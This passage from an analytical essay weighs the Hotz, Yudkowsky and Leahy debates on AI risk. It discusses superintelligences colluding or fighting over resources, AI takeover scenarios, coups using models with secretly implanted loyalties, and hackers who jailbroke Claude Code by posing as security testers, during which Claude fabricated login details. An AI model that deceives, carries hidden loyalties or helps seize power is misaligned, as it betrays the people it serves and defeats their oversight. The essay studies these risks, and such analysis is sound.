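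(1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*) > *p* × *s*.

With *p* at 10 percent and *s* at 50 percent, *a* must exceed *b* by at least 5.6 percentage points. Someone as afraid of government as Hotz could easily believe it does. Hotz disregarded *s* because he thought only tyranny could enforce a ban, while Leahy took *s* seriously.

They also discussed who might use such a weapon. Leahy described a small group on Twitter, at the fringe of a movement for faster AI development called effective accelerationism, who want AI to replace humanity. He asked whether the world was more likely to die if these "death cultists" stole a powerful AI or if federal agents did. Hotz answered that the agents were more likely to kill everyone, which he said would take deliberate malice, while the accelerationists were more likely to kill a large majority. He also feared that a world government would keep people permanently contented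 by stimulating their brains, which he considered worse than a war that kills everyone.

This was a large concession, since most people would think the death of a large majority was reason enough to keep a weapon from the accelerationists, whatever the agents might do with it. Hotz's comparison with Signal supports his case only while the harm stays limited, because terrorists can use Signal to plan a bombing but the app doesn't make the bomb more powerful.

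### Planets, moons and suns

Yudkowsky doubted that people could rely on friendly AIs, even if they had many of them. He compared human minds to planets and some AIs to moons, small enough to stay in orbit and help. Other AIs would be suns, and he argued that these would work together against people. In his view, people and their friendly AIs could not match even one of these more powerful AIs, however many joined together.

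Hotz questioned both parts of the picture. On the arithmetic, he thought that large groups could be far more capable than their members, and that companies and governments were already superintelligent in this sense. He and Yudkowsky discussed the 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat a crowd of internet users who voted on each move. Hotz thought the crowd would have won easily with more practice. Yudkowsky replied that no group of humans, however much it practiced, could beat the chess program Stockfish 15. Chess favors Yudkowsky's side, because a vote among weak players can't produce a move that none of them sees. People can divide up more of the work in a war or an economy, so a group's size should matter more there.

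Hotz then asked why the two sides would be humans and machines, when humans mostly fight one another. He had told Leahy something similar, that if the liberals' AIs decided to wipe people out, the conservatives' AIs would strongly oppose it. He saw no way for a thousand AIs with different aims to all agree on killing everyone.

Leahy replied that the AIs would not have to agree with each other to harm people. Each could pursue some aim that had nothing to do with people, and together they could leave people without food, land or energy. Yudkowsky compared Hotz's hope to a perpetual motion machine, whose inventor adds gears until he can no longer find the mistake. He argued that if none of the AIs wants people to live and be free, no arrangement of them will make that happen. His conclusion follows if every powerful AI is misaligned, but not if some are aligned, and Hotz expected at least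 some to be on their owners' side. The protection Hotz wants from competition therefore depends on solving alignment for some of the strongest AIs.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Near the end of the debate, Hotz and Yudkowsky found a narrower disagreement, which Hotz called the crux, over whether superintelligent AIs with different aims could make a deal and keep it.

They used the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle from game theory. Suppose two AIs, A and B, each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate by honoring a truce or defect by attacking. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

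| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A does better by defecting in both cases, and so does B. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would have got by cooperating. Hotz wrote on his geohot blog that he was "99% sure" that complex systems in the real world, with limited time, could not escape this result.

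Two players can escape the prisoner's dilemma if each is a computer program that can read the other's code. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Barasz, Christiano, Yudkowsky and others, shows how. One of its programs, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. No such proof exists for an opponent that always defects, so FairBot defects against it.

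Two FairBots will cooperate with each other, even though each first needs a proof that the other will cooperate. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a formal system that can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true" can also prove *P*. Let *P* be the statement that the two FairBots cooperate. If *P* is provable, both programs will find the proof and cooperate, which makes *P* true. The formal system can prove this from their code alone. By Löb's theorem it can then prove *P*, so both programs find the proof and cooperate.

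The original FairBot has unlimited time to search for proofs. Andrew Critch later proved a version of the theorem for programs that check only proofs up to a certain length, and two such programs still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) found in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that a change in the design can reverse the outcome. Two copies of a program that cooperates unless it can prove its opponent will defect end up defecting against each other, even though the program sounds friendlier than FairBot. This happens because the argument from Löb's theorem now applies to the statement that they defect.

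Hotz knew of the 2014 result and thought it irrelevant to real AIs. He expected them to remain "inscrutable weight matrices," so nobody could prove anything of the kind about them. He also said that his source code was the last thing he would give someone he was negotiating with. Yudkowsky expected superintelligences to be motivated and clever enough to find a solution, and he did not think they would still be inscrutable to one another.

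An AI could keep its own workings secret and write a small, readable program to negotiate for it. This answers Hotz's point about source code, but the other side still has to know that the AI will obey the program's decision and that the code it has read is the code being run. A dishonest AI could show one program and run another. Special hardware can help. Many phones contain a security chip that signs messages with a secret key the rest of the phone can't read, and a similar chip could certify which code an AI is running. But both AIs would have to trust the chip's maker, and Hotz became famous by breaking into devices whose makers thought they were secure.

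So Hotz has a strong case against proofs of cooperation between large neural networks, at least as they now exist. His conclusion that AIs will always betray one another is much weaker, because the one-shot game leaves out the most common reason to keep a promise: the parties expect to meet again. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability *r*, and either AI will defect forever once the other has betrayed it. Continued cooperation is worth 3/(1 − *r*) on average. Betrayal brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, for an average total of 5 + *r*/(1 − *r*). Cooperation is at least as good whenever *r* is one half or more. Neither AI has to read any code, but each must be able to tell when the other has cheated.

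AIs with the same aim don't face the dilemma. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face were copies of one model, and if millions of people ran the same few downloaded models, Hotz's many AIs might be less independent than he hopes. *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a response to the debate, adds that AIs might negotiate better than humans even if they can't make unbreakable pacts.

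### If the AIs fight each other

Patel asked Hotz why it would save anyone if the AIs never managed to cooperate, as Hotz predicted. Hotz closed by describing superintelligences fighting one another over resources forever while humans went on fighting humans, and he was content with that outcome.

Mowshowitz, in notes on the debate, said he did not understand this "at all." He thought such a conflict would escalate far faster than Hotz expected, and that even if it did not, it would eventually lead to a future with no humans and nothing that humans value. A war between two AIs can kill the people who live where they fight, even if neither AI is targeting them. If people tried to play the AIs off against each other, the AIs would be more likely to manipulate the people, because the AIs would be smarter.

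Hotz replied that humans would not be the easiest target. He said he would fight back with the help of his own AI and other people, and that an AI looking for matter would do better to start with Jupiter. He thought AIs might come back for the Earth once they had used up the other planets and surrounded the sun with solar collectors, but he put that about a thousand years away and regarded it as a problem for future generations.

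The delay depends heavily on the rate of growth. The Moon, Mars, Mercury, Jupiter's moons and the asteroid belt together have a mass of about 1.4 × 10^24 kilograms. If the machines started with 10^15 kilograms of equipment, roughly the mass of everything humans have built, they would need about 30 doublings to use all of it. That would take about 700 years if they doubled every 23 years, which Hotz took to be the economy's present pace. But in his geohot post he looked forward to an economy that doubled every two years, a prospect he called "awesome," and at that rate it would take 60 years. Waste heat and transport would slow the later stages, but many people alive today could still live to see the machines run out of easier targets.

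An AI might also have a reason to act against people before turning to Jupiter. Yudkowsky thought it would do this first, because humans who had built one superintelligence could build another to compete with it.

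## Can the danger from people be separated from the danger from AI?

An AI that never turned on its owner could still help a tyrant by doing work that rulers have always needed other people to do. A president who orders the army to fire on a crowd needs soldiers who will obey, and a government that wants to jail its opponents needs police officers, clerks and judges. If enough of them refuse, these orders won't be carried out.

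Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider what would happen if AI could do the jobs of soldiers and officials. A head of state could replace them with AI loyal to him alone, and would no longer need their consent. The head of an AI company could secretly make its models loyal to him, so that military robots using them would pass the army's security tests and later carry out a coup for him. Or a few senior people could keep a superhuman AI to themselves and use its help with weapons, strategy and hacking to become too powerful to stop. Davidson and colleagues think that even one person could seize power with AI, including in an established democracy.

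This is a stronger argument for Hotz's ranking of the dangers than his own chicken man, because it doesn't require intelligence to bring godlike power, only machines that can do the work of soldiers and clerks. It is still a forecast, since nobody has carried out such a coup. The remedy also differs from Hotz's. Davidson and colleagues want developers to check models for secret loyalties and share the strongest models with several independent institutions, and they want governments to buy from more than one supplier. Giving everyone a copy would not solve secret loyalties, because anyone who downloads a model also gets whatever loyalties its developer put in it.

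### Washington takes control of releases

Hotz told Leahy in 2023 that he feared government getting control of AGI, and in 2026 the US government took a step in that direction. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the steps. An executive order of June 2 created a "voluntary framework" for the most capable models and said that nothing in it authorized mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) described this as a ban on foreigners using Fable, but Anthropic shut off access for everyone. On June 26, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of "trusted partners" at the government's request, and the government approved a broad launch in July.

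Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center's article, notes in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration still had not published the framework by October. Outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had access to it. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had called the arrangement a de facto licensing regime, and Just Security warned that the order could let the government and developers keep a model among "trusted partners" indefinitely. That is very close to the arrangement Hotz told Fridman he could not respect, in which only "trusted authorities" have AI.

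The episode shows that a government can take a hosted model away from the public within days and without a new law. Someone running an open-weight model at home would have kept access to it, so Hotz's remedy would have worked here. But the government used ordinary legal powers, and these accounts don't show it using the withdrawn models against anyone. Anthropic restored access on July 1.

The government's motive is also disputed. According to Masnick (2026), the trigger was a jailbreak that Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, reported to the government. A reader commenting on Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that officials were not very worried about the model and wanted to hurt a company they were already feuding with. The Center for American Progress allows that the action may have been legitimate but objects that secret rules invite abuse.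 It gives the example of a president who lets his own party use a new model before an election while the other party has to wait.

*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026) traces the feud to Anthropic's request for assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, as Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* reported. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) explains that in August a California court found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation. But in September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability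 to influence its own models was a security risk.

This dispute bears on the coup argument. A soldier can refuse an unlawful order, and a developer can train a model to refuse one, but the government wanted a model whose maker could not impose such limits. That doesn't show that the government planned a coup or had built the weapons in question. Anthropic's position also raises the problem Hotz cares about, since a private company would be deciding what an elected government may do. But the dispute points to a problem with Hotz's Plan L too. He wants an AI that "never refuses a request," and such an AI would obey a general's order to fire on a crowd.

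### A small team with a large staff

People are already misusing AI. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to target about thirty organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. The hackers broke into a few of the targets.

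The hackers needed fewer skilled helpers, much as a ruler with robot soldiers would. But Anthropic's percentage measures how much of the work Claude did, not how much harm it added, and a well-funded state agency might have broken into the same targets without AI. Claude also invented some results, such as login details that didn't work. Both sides of the debate over open release can cite the case. Anthropic could cut the hackers off by banning their accounts, which wouldn't have worked if they had downloaded the model. But a foreign government was able to use the model even though its weights were closed.

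The case is only partly an example of an obedient AI in bad hands, because the misuse succeeded in part through a failure of Claude's training. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such attacks, but the hackers got its help by pretending to work for a security company that was testing its clients' defenses.

### Leahy's reply

In the 2023 debate, Leahy took Hotz's fear of people seriously. He called the misuse of AGI "a horrible, dangerous outcome" and said that a controllable superintelligence in the hands of a sadistic psychopath would be, in a sense, worse than a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI that destroys humanity as a side effect of making as many paperclips as possible. The paperclip maximizer would kill people, but a sadist might keep them alive to suffer. Leahy thought such outcomes would come almost entirely from misuse.

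He objected that nobody would get far enough to wield a superintelligence. He expected that, unless people solved hard technical problems first, superintelligences would fight and work with one another and ignore humans. He thought a group of clever people could solve these problems in about ten years, but said there was a deadline.

Leahy was also more optimistic than Hotz about people. He called it a miracle that two adult men can meet without killing each other, since male chimpanzees from rival bands often can't. So he worried about misalignment even though he recognized that human wickedness exists and does harm.

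The two men's fears differ in how many people hold powerful AI and in whether it obeys them.

| | The AI obeys its holder | The AI does not obey |
|---|---|---|
| **Few holders** | Hotz's main fear is a government or company with "godlike powers." Leahy agrees that this could be worse than extinction. | Leahy and Yudkowsky fear that whoever builds superintelligence first will lose control of it. |
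| **Many holders** | Leahy fears that people who want humanity dead will use it. Hotz accepts this risk. | Leahy and Yudkowsky fear that the AIs will leave people with nothing. Hotz expects them to be busy fighting each other. |

Hotz's remedy changes how many people hold AI, which is a different problem from whether the AI obeys, the one alignment research addresses. A world could need both. A commenter made this point about a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by BrianK, who wrote that people should be more afraid of AI that does what humans want, because "the real danger is us." The commenter disliked the word "real" because it implies that there can be only one danger. BrianK was worried about how people would treat animals, and the commenter replied that nobody can guarantee an AI's compassion for animals if they can't guarantee anything about its behavior. Similarly, a developer who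 wants an AI to refuse to help with a coup has to know how to make that refusal last.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose powerful AI obeys its holders with probability *a*. Let *m* be the chance of catastrophe if it does not obey, and *h* the chance of catastrophe if it does. The total risk is

risk = (1 − *a*)*m* + *ah*.

The numbers below are invented and are useful only for seeing which disagreements matter. In *Who Owns the Machines?*, Duncan (2026) dismisses even experts' estimates of extinction risk as "vibes with a percent sign," and these numbers have less basis than those estimates.

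Let *a* be 0.8 and *m* be 0.5. Suppose that *h* is 0.3 when a few people hold powerful AI and falls to 0.1 when everyone has it. Spreading AI, Hotz's remedy, then nearly halves the total risk, from 0.34 to 0.18, but misalignment accounts for 0.10 of what remains, which is more than half. Now suppose that AI is much less likely to obey, as Leahy expected of superintelligence, so that *a* is 0.1.

| Chance that AI obeys | Risk with few holders | Risk with many holders |
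|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

With the lower value of *a*, spreading AI makes almost no difference, so two people could agree completely about how dangerous tyrants are and still disagree about open release.

The calculation assumes that spreading AI lowers *h*. If many of the new holders used their AIs to build weapons, *h* could rise instead, and if it rose above 0.3 with everything else unchanged, the conclusion would reverse. The calculation also treats all catastrophes as equally bad and holds *a* and *m* constant. But wide release could lower *a* if rival developers skipped safety work to keep up, or if owners removed a model's safeguards. In the first row of the table, *a* would have to fall from 0.8 to below 0.4 before spreading AI did more harm than good.

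The value of *m* could move either way. Hotz expects other AIs to contain a rogue one, which would lower it. It would rise if there were more rogue AIs and nobody could switch off the downloaded copies. If *a* stays the same, spreading AI reduces the total risk only when

*a* × (fall in *h*) > (1 − *a*) × (rise in *m*).

If *a* is 0.8, the left side is 0.16. Since *m* can't exceed 1, the right side is at most 0.10, so Hotz's remedy helps even if every disobedient AI causes a catastrophe. If *a* is 0.1, a rise in *m* from 0.50 to 0.53 is enough to make spreading AI the worse choice.

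A comment on *AI-Enabled Coups* gives a reason *m* may be higher when only a few people have AI. Someone who used AI to seize a country would have to trust it to carry out the coup, and could not easily have humans control it at the same time. A misaligned AI could then take power for itself. If this is right, a tyrant who replaces his army with machines increases both dangers, and Hotz has another argument for spreading AI. The commenter added that if the AIs did hand the country to the person who ordered the coup, that would be evidence that alignment was working.

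### Whom should an aligned AI obey?

Solving alignment would not determine who controls the AI. In the example with few holders, raising *a* from 0.8 to 1 reduces the total risk only from 0.34 to 0.30, because the holders are still dangerous. If a permanent tyranny is twice as bad as a catastrophe caused by a disobedient AI, the expected harm rises from 0.58 to 0.60. More obedient AI makes the world safer only if the people it obeys are less dangerous than a disobedient AI would be. Leahy's remark about the sadistic psychopath implies the same, although he did not draw that conclusion.

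Measures against misalignment can also give more power to a few people. In May, when the White House was reportedly considering vetting models before release, Loesel (2026) argued that vetting would give the executive branch great leverage over AI companies and could become a tool of authoritarianism. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier." According to *The Perfect Apocalypse* (Bryant, 2026), Amodei warned that swarms of rogue AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. Stratechery's *Technology and Society* called Amodei's proposal unrealistic and "mostly geared to political control of AI."

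Duncan broadens the charge, much as Hotz would, to a handful of companies that he thinks are using the fear of rogue AI to lock everyone else out of the technology. He compares extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, which deserves somebody's attention but should not dictate a civilization's policies. He does worry about cheap AI-powered hacking, because many power and water systems run on old protocols that accept commands from anyone who can connect to them. But a warning can be true even if a company profits from it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face gave people a reason to fear rogue AI even if they don't trust Amodei.

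Control over releases can be public and shared. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict a dangerous model temporarily, as long as the government discloses its reasons, courts can review the decision and Congress can overrule it. This would leave a president with much less power than the unpublished framework does, though it would not satisfy someone who distrusts all three branches of government, as Hotz may.

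### Hotz in November 2026

In July 2026 Hotz wrote that he "used to be one of these people" who read Yudkowsky and expected AI to improve itself explosively, until he tried to make physical products. He thought machines, or a human-machine hybrid, would probably succeed humanity, but only in the long term.

By November he sounded much more alarmed. *My Empire of Dirt* (geohot, 2026), posted on November 17, accuses Anthropic of pursuing a singleton, a single agent or group with unchallengeable control over the world. After recursive self-improvement, he wrote, AI agents would work for other agents, and the economy would no longer need suppliers, customers or "you." He argued that such an economy wouldn't need Amodei, AI researchers or the US government either.

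Hotz also gave a new reason for not having believed in AI doom. He had assumed that nobody capable would be "stupid enough to summon the demon and think it would serve them," but now he thought he had found people who would.

This is largely a misalignment argument, although in 2023 Hotz ridiculed the idea of a machine rebelling against its creator. In his account, Anthropic's leaders want an AI that serves them and get one that doesn't. Leahy predicted this outcome in 2023, when he asked why a farmer would keep chickens he no longer needed. An AI that didn't need people could still look after them, but Hotz calls the AI a "demon" and plainly doesn't expect it to look after anyone.

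He still blamed people. In his telling, the demon comes only because some people are grandiose enough to summon it, and a war between humans causes the deaths. He expected the attempt to lead to World War III, not the end of humanity, because other countries would resist domination and the takeoff would be too slow to stop them. He linked that prediction to an earlier post, "First Strike," and his view that such a war would be "the good outcome" to another, "Pray for Chaos." The bad outcome was a magical takeover that ended all resistance, which he was 99 percent sure could not happen. He expected China and its allies to win if the war lasted more than a year, because they could produce more.

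So the post describes a single chain of events in which people who want control build an AI they can't control, and others go to war to stop them. Either restraint or successful alignment could break the chain, although alignment alone would leave the world with the singleton Hotz fears. His evidence about Anthropic's motives is weak. He quotes no plan for a singleton, and Amodei had publicly called for slower progress two months before the post.

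Hotz posted *AI is Now Smarter than Me* (geohot, 2026) on November 30, after new models had beaten him at his own work. He gave several models the first week's assignment from a programming course. Only OpenAI's Astra 6.2 passed all the hidden tests, and its code was a third as long as the code from three of its rivals. Google's Gemini Neon wrote better code for graphics chips than he could. He had expected progress to level off, and now called that "dumb."

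These results made him take AI safety more seriously and left him "even more scared" of recursive self-improvement and the singleton. He thought so much existing software was inefficient that much better software could get far more out of today's chips, and he called this "a bit of a powder keg." Someone might gain a decisive advantage and think they could wipe out everyone else, which he considered unlikely but "not 0." Leahy had raised the same possibility in 2023, saying that somebody might discover an algorithm good enough to run a human-level AI on a cell phone. That possibility also supports Leahy's old objection to Hotz's cap on shares of the world's computing power.

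He remained less worried about large numbers of people misusing AI. He thought that if hacking favored attackers for a while, there might be disruption in 2027 on the scale of COVID, but that people had lived without the internet before and could do so again.

Hotz also changed his mind about a pause, at least in principle. He had told Leahy that anything resembling one would be worse than releasing the technology to everyone. Now he wrote that if people could "somehow magically pause AI, I'd be onboard," but he feared that in practice a pause would centralize power. He would rather face unforgiving "Nature" than cruel "Psychopaths," and he wished for better institutions.

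That leaves a narrower disagreement with Leahy, over whether anyone can enforce a pause without handing power to the wrong people. The invented numbers show why this is hard to settle. Suppose a pause raises *a* from 0.8 to 0.9. The pause then beats spreading AI only if *h* stays below about 0.14, but *h* was 0.3 with few holders. If *a* instead starts at 0.1 and the pause raises it to 0.5, the pause is better if *h* stays below 0.42. Someone who expects AI to disobey can therefore accept much more concentrated power to gain time to work on alignment.

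Hotz would not make that exchange. He ran Kimi K3.1, an open-weight model, on his own machines and hoped to have something local that was "clearly smarter than me" within a year or two. He thanked the labs that still released their models. Near the end of the post he wrote, "I pray the superintelligences are merciful." People need mercy only from something that can decide for itself whether to harm them, and if an AI always did what its owner wanted, the owner would make that decision.
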